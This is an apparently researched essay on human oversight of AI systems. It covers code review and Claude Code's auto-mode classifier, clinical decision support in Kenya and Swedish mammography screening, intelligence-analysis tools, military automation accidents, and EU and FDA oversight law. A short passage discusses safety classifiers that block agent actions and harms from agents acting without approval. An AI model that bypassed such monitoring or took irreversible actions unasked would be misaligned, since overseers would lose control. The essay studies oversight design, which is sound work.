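In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose a workflow of five AI-supported stages, from creating a pull request to looking back on it, in which reviewers become supervisors of agents and keep control of key decisions. Like Mitchell and colleagues, they want to preserve human judgment, and they list automation bias among the problems to solve. But they start with a sequence of agents' tasks and fit the person into it, whereas Mitchell and colleagues first ask what a supervisor can realistically pay attention to.

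### The case for fewer prompts

If people refuse so few dangerous commands, a company could reasonably stop asking for their approval. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

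Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because an AI model graded the harm and the sessions were not randomly assigned to a mode.

Some companies also want to remove people from code review. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." On this view, a team should judge software by whether it works, and reading every line only slows the team down. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied offers some support, since human review declined there without a rise in reverted changes. But people still reviewed about two thirds of the company's pull requests,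 so its records can't show what would happen if they reviewed none.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors. Some damage also happens before there is an outcome to review. A team can undo a bad code change but can't recall a password that an agent has published. Checking outcomes is therefore better suited to reversible work, and irreversible actions are better blocked outright or left to a human to decide. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each item himself when Claude reviews a pull request on his behalf, because that work affects other teams.

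Mitchell and colleagues agree with the other side in favoring automated checks and fewer, larger decisions, and neither side defends asking users to approve every command. They disagree about how to use the attention this frees. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Unless those companies also add reviewers or let AI approve more of the code, the time developers save on prompts will become extra review work for their colleagues.

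## Clinical systems in daily use

Repository records show which changes reviewers approved, but rarely whether those approvals were correct. Health services can sometimes find out later whether a decision was correct, because a patient comes back still ill or a cancer registry records a tumor that screening missed. Researchers have used such follow-up to study two AI systems in routine care. In a Kenyan clinic network, the AI comments on the clinician's work during the visit. In a Swedish screening program, the AI's score determines how many radiologists read each mammogram.

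### Comments on the clinician's own work

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the officer's notes to a language model for feedback.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which officers had pressed the button between July and September 2024, when the system used GPT-4o. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of these the officer's final notes reflected it at least in part. Officers made less use of good advice. When their original notes posed a risk to the patient, they reduced that risk after seeing the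 AI's feedback only about 22% of the time.

Officers seemed to take up 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of helpful advice. Inertia may explain much of the gap, because the notes did not change after the AI's feedback in 62% of visits. An audit of the most serious cases found that most involved an omission by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who left that treatment in place would appear to have followed harmful advice.

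In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, a version that runs automatically, described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Whenever an officer fills in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her decision. Like AIDA, the blood bank program, AI Consult is a critic, because it comments on what the officer has already entered.

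Timing was hard to get right. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It added the green check mark because officers had been waiting to see whether an alert would appear. Replies slowed once many officers were using the tool at once, and engineers had to rework the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

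### What the alerts changed

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the alerts to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. The model also ran for the other half, but its alerts were hidden. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which group an officer belonged to then graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

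After a one-month settling-in period, officers with alerts made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so most errors still occurred.

During the settling-in month, the alerts made little difference. Officers who could see them ended 35% to 40% of visits with a problem still flagged red, about the same as officers who could not. Penda then started coaching, in which managers told each officer how often she left visits "in red" and how she ranked among her colleagues, and respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool. The rate fell to 20% among officers with alerts and stayed at 40% among those without. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable by then,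 so the coaching may not explain the whole drop.

The "left in red" rate measures officers' compliance with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. In this it resembles the count of accepted drafts in the machine-centered hospital, although the rest of Penda's design is human-centered. Penda had checked the red alerts and found them generally sound, so the target was reasonable. A clinic with a less accurate model could do harm by using the same target.

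The graders' assessments also show how much the colors are worth. The table covers both groups, including alerts that officers never saw.

| Final color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colors correspond to real problems, but a green check mark is weak reassurance, since one diagnosis in five was still wrong or incomplete. The grades themselves are also uncertain, because two physicians grading the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

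Officers with alerts spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for officers without them. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

### Did patients do better?

Better clinical notes don't always lead to better care. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and 3.8% of those in the alert group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be due to chance.

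*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a randomized trial designed to measure the effect on patients. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose officers did not.

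After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

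Officers with AI Consult again wrote better notes, with about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. Their median consultation took 11 minutes, the same as for officers without it, so the extra time in the earlier study may not be inherent to the design.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of cases and unsafe to some degree in 4%. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 72% of cases, the panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. If the panel was right, much of the possible benefit was lost after the AI gave good advice. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to act on alerts.

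Some benefits may be too rare for a trial this size to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

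### A screening program organized around the AI's score

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, 105,934 women screened in 2021 and 2022 were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read this way or with support from an AI program called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain the workflow in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

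Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The program also flags roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back for tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists could see the AI's score from the start. Its marks on suspicious areas were hidden at first, and radiologists were supposed to turn them on only at the end of their reading. The design is machine-centered in that the score determines how much human attention each mammogram gets, but radiologists still search the image before they see the AI's marks.

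Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew a mammogram was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. They called this a "beneficial bias", which amounts to using anchoring on purpose.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers in the trial's final results. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

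| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Under this machine-organized design, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. No human-centered design described so far has evidence this strong from routine care.

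The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, cite the interim count of 244 cancers found with AI and 203 without, among the first 80,000 women. That leaves 94 with AI and 59 without among the remaining 26,000 or so. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more, though chance could explain part of the change.

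Finding more cancers is only useful if they would have caused harm. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, compared with 45 in the other group. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. Conti and colleagues saw a possible sign of overdiagnosis in the interim figures. The full results are more reassuring, because the number of low-grade in situ cancers did not rise and most of the additional cancers were invasive. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

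### Why the Swedish design worked

Screening suits this kind of workflow because radiologists answer the same question for every woman: whether her images show signs of cancer. In this trial, all the images also came from one model of mammography machine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, an article on the German program, describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Penda's officers, by contrast, may see a feverish child and then an adult with chest pain.

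Program managers can also measure the AI's errors, because biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which women had cancer. In a study of Norwegian screening records, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the Transpara version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the Swedish rules, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single radiologist who had been told that the risk was not high. The design is most vulnerable when the AI gives a cancer a low score, although some of these cancers may not have been visible yet and MASAI found no increase in interval cancers.

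Error rates can change after a program is installed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on live cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that they had to reset the AI's threshold. MASAI had a milder version of this problem. The manufacturer had calibrated Transpara to give about a tenth of examinations the top score, but only 7.2% received it.

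Finally, a trained radiologist read every mammogram. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. As a group, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the extra-high-risk flag, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. This helps explain why false alarms did not rise. In the earlier screening study with AI as first reader, by contrast, the second reader failed to dismiss many of the AI's false alarms.

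MASAI compared a package of routing, scores and hidden marks with no AI, so it can't show which part produced the gain, or whether a more human-centered use of Transpara would have done better. A screening program could use the score to decide which mammograms need a second reader but hide it from the first reader until she has recorded her opinion. That would keep nearly all of the reduction in readings and remove the risk that a low score makes her less careful, but it would also remove the bias that Hernström and colleagues thought beneficial.

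### What override rates can and can't show

The rate at which clinicians override an alert means little unless someone checks a sample of cases to find out whether the clinicians were right, though hospitals often judge alerts by it. Swedish radiologists overrode about 61% of the extra-high-risk flags, and screening improved. Penda's officers completely ignored only 23% of red alerts, yet the expert panel thought most of their decisions about the advice were unjustified.

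The best-known failure involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can trigger an alert. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their hospital's patients in 2021, its area under the curve was 0.63. This means the model would score a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged nearly a fifth of hospital stays but missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

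An alert like this is poorly suited to clinicians, who need to notice sepsis before it becomes obvious and gain nothing from an alert about a patient they are already treating. In a 2024 evaluation, Michigan researchers counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a sign that they already suspected an infection. On that measure, the model did little better than chance. Epic has since revised the model and lets hospitals tune it to their own patients, so the 2021 figures show the risk of using untested alerts but don't measure the current product's performance.

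*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a clinician can recognize an output that plainly contradicts what she sees, but that routine use did not expose the sepsis model's poor performance across patients. Better oversight at the bedside would not have been enough to reveal it, because one doctor sees too few cases to estimate an error rate and may never learn about the patients the model missed. The hospital has to compare the model's scores with patient outcomes. Hidden alerts like Penda's are a practical way to do this before anyone relies on a model, since a clinic can run it silently and count what it would have flagged.

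### Skill after months with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs help by marking possible growths on the live video. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors in a randomized trial of 685 patients found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used such a program, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small.

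A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. Few studies of oversight measure skill this way.

The study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Critics also noted that the clinics performed many more colonoscopies after introducing AI, so haste or fatigue could have lowered detection. Even if AI use was the cause, doctors may have searched less carefully without losing the ability to search well. In that case, they may only need a reminder that the AI is off, rather than the practice they would need to regain lost skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal from a single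 study, which seems fair. A stronger test would give AI to randomly chosen doctors for a year and then have everyone work without it.

At Penda, by contrast, officers who saw the alerts improved. The share of their visits in which the AI's first check of any field came back red fell from 45% to 35% over about 11 weeks, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among officers who never saw the alerts. The share also fell when only treatments were counted. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI could point them out.

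However, the same AI both gave the alerts and assessed the improvement. Officers may partly have learned what GPT-4o expects to find in a note, and by the end of the study those with alerts were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. They also knew that the AI would check their work. The study did not test whether the improvement lasted without the AI.

The contrast fits the idea that people keep a skill by using it. Penda's officers decide first and then get comments, while a colonoscopy program can mark a growth before the doctor notices it. But the two studies differ in nearly everything else, including the task, the clinicians' training and how the researchers measured skill, so they are only weak evidence that critiquing prevents deskilling. Swedish radiologists also practiced searching every mammogram unaided, because the AI's marks stayed hidden until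 the end. MASAI's published results do not include a test of how well those radiologists read without AI afterward.

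## Intelligence analysis: prototypes, practitioner studies and inquiries

An intelligence analyst turns incomplete and sometimes deceptive information into a judgment that officials can act on, such as whether one country is about to invade another. Analysts may never learn whether a judgment was right, whereas doctors can often check a diagnosis against a later scan. Most intelligence work is also secret. There is therefore much less public evidence on AI oversight in intelligence analysis than in medicine or software. No published experiment appears to compare how accurate analysts are with machine-centered and human-centered designs.

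### What an analyst answers for

US intelligence analysts work under Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets out the directive's requirements in *Analytic Standards* (2015). The Director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, distinguish evidence from assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternatives. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would change their judgment.

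Analysts must state likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is how probable the event is, on a fixed scale where "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Confidence is how well supported the judgment is, including by the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst can have high confidence that the odds of an invasion are roughly even, or low confidence that an invasion is likely.

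This makes an AI's draft hard to approve without close review. If the draft calls an invasion "likely", the analyst has to decide whether the evidence supports a probability of 55–80% and how far to trust that evidence. She can't do either without going through much of the reasoning herself.

British analysts have a similar responsibility. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, an Alan Turing Institute study, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) concluded that whoever produces an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the accuracy and error rates of any AI used in it. But they also argued that refusing to use AI could breach the British standard of comprehensive coverage, because AI can search far more material than people can.

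Reviewers can grade reports against the US standards. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* found that these grades were at least fairly reliable, and more reliable after training. Researchers could use the grades to compare reports written with different AI designs, though a well-argued report can still be wrong.

### Where an AI can enter the work

In 2005, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card described analysis as two connected loops. Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues call this model one of the most influential in training and practice (*Human-Machine Collaboration in Intelligence Analysis*, 2022). In the foraging loop, the analyst searches for information, filters it and collects the useful parts in evidence files. In the sensemaking loop, she organizes the evidence, forms hypotheses, builds a case and presents it. She can also return to earlier steps. If she forms a new hypothesis, for example, she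 may go back to reports she had set aside.

In 2022, Toniolo and colleagues found that existing tools for intelligence analysis mostly collected and displayed data or helped weigh hypotheses the analyst already had. Analysts still formed the hypotheses themselves. Language models can now attempt every step of the analysis, including writing the final report.

The earlier analysts use AI in their work, the harder its errors are to see. If the AI discards an important report while filtering, the draft contains no trace of that report, like the nodule missing from the radiologist's draft. An analyst who starts from a finished draft also has less reason to go back to the discarded material.

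### Drafting the report or challenging the analyst's draft

*SmartBook* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is a system that drafts situation reports from news articles. It groups the articles by event, and GPT-4 writes "strategic questions" about each event. Other models extract relevant claims, and a language model summarizes the five best extracts for each question, with citations. The analyst then edits the draft.

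The researchers interviewed ten analysts with government or military experience, designed the system with them, and describe their approach as human-centered. Six of the ten were content to review the AI's work as they would a junior colleague's, while four wanted substantial control over things like its sources and narrative. The workflow is still largely machine-centered, because the AI chooses the questions and the evidence before the analyst begins. A senior analyst would normally write the questions.

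The same ten analysts and two Canadian decision-makers then tried the system and gave their opinions. All ten analysts thought it would help, and eight found its information accurate and reliable. They scrutinized its sources at first but checked less as they got used to it. In the researchers' automated check, 97% of sentences had a citation, but the cited sources fully supported only 69.2% of sentences. The checking model makes mistakes, but the analysts were apparently checking less while roughly three sentences in ten still needed attention. The decision-makers cared more about speed and format than about sources, so they would probably not catch what an analyst missed.

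One expert also edited 94 of the summaries to professional standards, removing less than 2.5% of the text and mostly adding evidence. Gangi Reddy and colleagues conclude that the drafts are a valuable foundation. However, anchoring on the drafts could also explain why the expert removed so little, and nobody wrote the same sections from scratch for comparison.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, chose the opposite arrangement for its *REASON* program. The analyst writes the draft and the software comments on it, much like a grammar checker. It suggests evidence she has not considered, including evidence against her view, and points out strengths and weaknesses in her reasoning. It also helps her see which explanation has the most supporting evidence, so the design combines critiquing with some hypothesis-driven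 support.

IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites an intelligence failure as motivation. Virtually all US intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Intelligence agencies discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and signs of the fabrication never reached policymakers. A critic could have flagged how much depended on a single source. But some of the contrary evidence was already known, and a warning does little if people dismiss it, as clinical officers in Nairobi often did with well-founded alerts.

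IARPA planned nearly four years of work and rightly included an independent team to test whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence and write better reports. The program's page lists no results, and none appear to be public as of early December 2026.

REASON's manager, Steven Rieber, has said that analysts often lack the time to step away from their work to use a structured method, according to SC Magazine's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA*. A tool that critiques drafts within their writing software would therefore suit them. But busy analysts may also let an AI write the first draft. *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, the CIA's generative AI tool. If Osiris drafts a report and REASON critiques it, one AI is checking another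 without the analyst ever having committed to her own view.

*GroundWork* (2026) describes a newer prototype in which the analyst writes competing judgments instead of a single draft. In its demonstration scenario, she asks whether the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years. She writes two opposing answers and weighs both against the same evidence. The evidence supports neither answer well and doesn't favor one over the other. An AI asked to draft a conclusion might well have chosen one, but she reports this lack of a clear answer as her main finding and lists milestones that would change it.

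### What researchers have tested

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested language models without analysts. It used three training exercises, each with 41 to 111 short intelligence reports, some of which contain clues to a hidden plot. The models, which included GPT-4, summarized the reports well but rarely connected the clues. In one exercise, terrorists have hidden a dirty bomb on a ship. The models described the ship but never inferred that its cargo might be dangerous.

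The models also filtered reports imperfectly. On the 41-report exercise, the best version scored 0.81 on a measure that penalizes both missing relevant reports and including irrelevant ones. A filter would score about the same by finding 20 of the 25 relevant reports and letting in five irrelevant ones. These results are old. Preliminary tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 already showed substantial improvement, and models have advanced greatly since. The experiment measured only the models' output, so it can't show whether an analyst would have noticed what the models missed.

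Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) ran a pilot with four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force. Their system runs offline and finds relevant passages in a manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. The analysts answered ten multiple-choice questions using only the manual, and the system answered the same questions.

| | Correct answers out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts (average) | 9.5 | 26.5 |
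| System, answers only | 8 | 7.1 |
| System, with written justifications | 8 | 20.3 |

The system scored the same as the lowest-scoring of the four analysts, which the abstract describes as matching the human score. The other three analysts answered every question correctly. Most of the system's speed also came from leaving out the justifications that Dantas and colleagues consider essential for checking its answers. With justifications included, it was slower than the fastest analyst.

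None of the four used the AI, so the pilot measured their unaided knowledge and their opinion of the workload. They rated the mental demand of writing a target report by hand at 6 out of 7. In the next phase, analysts will write reports with the system's help. The plan is to measure workload, usability, trust and willingness to adopt the system, but not the accuracy of the reports.

Toniolo and colleagues gathered only opinions of their tool, CISpaces, which lets analysts map which evidence supports or undermines each hypothesis and trace a claim to its origin. In their example, the claim that emergency crews may be using local water rests on a report that is a year too old. Without that claim, one hypothesis no longer explains why people are falling ill. Six expert analysts from Britain and the US watched a ten-minute video of the tool and completed a questionnaire. Their answers were mostly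 favorable, but they had not used the tool.

Interview studies describe what analysts and officials want or do. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis to support the design* draws on interviews with six analysts about how they make decisions. The Turing Institute consulted practitioners for a 2022 report on human-machine teaming. The report recommended involving analysts in building and testing the models they will use, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*.

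For the institute's 2024 study, Hughes and colleagues spent seven months on interviews, focus groups and a simulated exercise with senior officials. The executive summary doesn't give the number of participants. Officials were more confident that AI could identify events than that it could determine their causes, and they trusted its findings more when non-AI sources agreed. That is sensible if those sources are independent, but if an AI also chose which reports the analyst read, it may have selected ones that agree with its findings.

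One randomized experiment, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), did measure analysts' judgment. In it, 32 analysts made 2,544 judgments about whether images were real or AI-generated, and training made them better at telling the difference. Analysts need this skill to evaluate sources, but the experiment did not test how they handle advice from an AI.

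The closest observation of oversight in real work comes from cybersecurity. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) follows analysts who used an AI to write reports on security alerts. They distrusted the reports until they could check screenshots of the underlying lookups, and they changed verdicts they disagreed with and caught a few errors. But they were using an unofficial tool at their own risk, so they might be less careful with one their managers had approved. Watching analysts catch errors also doesn't show how many they missed. Researchers have barely begun to study that problem, and *Who's Sense is This?* (2026) notes that over-reliance on AI has received little discussion in sensemaking.

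### Structured methods can also fail

Long before language models, intelligence agencies tried to improve analysts' reasoning with structured techniques. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists the hypotheses along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each hypothesis, and favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop her from looking only for evidence that supports her first idea.

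Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested the technique on 50 intelligence analysts in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Half had just been trained in it and used it, while the others worked as they liked. Both groups judged probabilities that the researchers could calculate exactly. Analysts who used the technique were better at assessing which information was useful, but their final judgments were slightly less accurate. In a related 2019 paper, Dhami, Belton and Mandel reported that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the evidence that the technique reduced confirmation bias was mixed.

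A statistical correction worked far better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

Rigid steps may be part of the problem. In a separate web-based experiment, people reasoned better with a flexible technique than with a fixed sequence of steps or no technique. It graded the quality of their reasoning, which is not the same as reaching the right answer.

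These results are a warning for hypothesis-driven AI, which shares the technique's basic idea. Software could fill in the table and make sure nobody skips a step, but the table would still leave out how probable each hypothesis was to begin with, as weights of evidence do on their own. A tool designed around how people reason can still make their judgments worse, so it needs the same accuracy tests as any other tool.

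### What military operators could see and decide

Official inquiries into military accidents provide evidence that studies of analysts lack, because investigators can reconstruct what the machine displayed and what people did. The operators in these accidents had minutes or less to judge a machine's conclusion, whereas an analyst may have days, but the problem is similar.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the jet's flight path fitted the criteria. Those criteria covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had.

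The operators saw what looked like a missile coming toward them. The jet did not answer the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the operators had only a limited picture of other air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

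Automation bias may have contributed, but the operators had little evidence against the computer's classification. To do better, they needed information to distinguish a jet from a missile, such as a fuller picture of the airspace.

Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach made sense for defending against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 5,000, it would produce about eight false missiles, nearly as many as the real ones. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and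 control.

People can also misread correct data from a machine. In 1988, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the plane climbing and sending a civilian signal, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. The Navy's inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how they read the data. The altitude appeared on a small readout, not on the large screens the commanders were watching. Asking the crew to form their own view first would not have helped, because they already had one, but a critic that flagged the plane's climb might have.

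## What laws require and what overseers say they need

The Patriot operators in Kuwait could have held their fire, but they had little information to base that choice on. A law on AI oversight can require developers or users to give overseers both the power to intervene and the means to use it well. The European Union and the United States have taken different approaches to this, but neither requires overseers to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's.

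### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs. The first requires that systems be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimizing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. The third requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these measures into the system or identify them for the *deployer*, the organization that uses it, to put in place.

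The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behavior
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system informs a human decision
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
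- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar.

Most of these duties concern understanding, interpreting and stopping the system. Only the power to disregard or override an output concerns a particular decision, and it leaves the overseer in the role Woods criticized, accepting or rejecting the machine's output. Article 14 doesn't specify when the overseer should see the output or how many errors they should catch.

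Both hospitals in the opening example could plausibly comply with the law. The radiologist who starts from a finished draft sees a heat map and a probability, can reject any finding, and could take a course on automation bias. A court might still decide that nobody can "effectively" oversee a draft that doesn't show what it left out, but the wording of the law doesn't settle this.

The duty on automation bias is especially weak because it requires only awareness. Even training in evaluating AI output did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial from wrong advice.

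The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. The protection is weaker if the same lookalikes tend to fool them both. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

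*EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the change, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the new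 dates hold whether or not the other standards are ready.

### The American test for decision support

The FDA's test is closer to the clinician's decision. It asks whether she can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and the answer helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device at all. Congress excluded some decision support software from that category in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the four criteria:

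- The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing her judgment.
- It lets her review the basis for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by identifying the software's inputs and explaining in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show which patient information is missing or uncertain. One of the agency's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has enough time and training to consider the options, but the software fails the criterion because she can't tell which parts of the patient's record it considered or which variables mattered most.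 Software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, also fails, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

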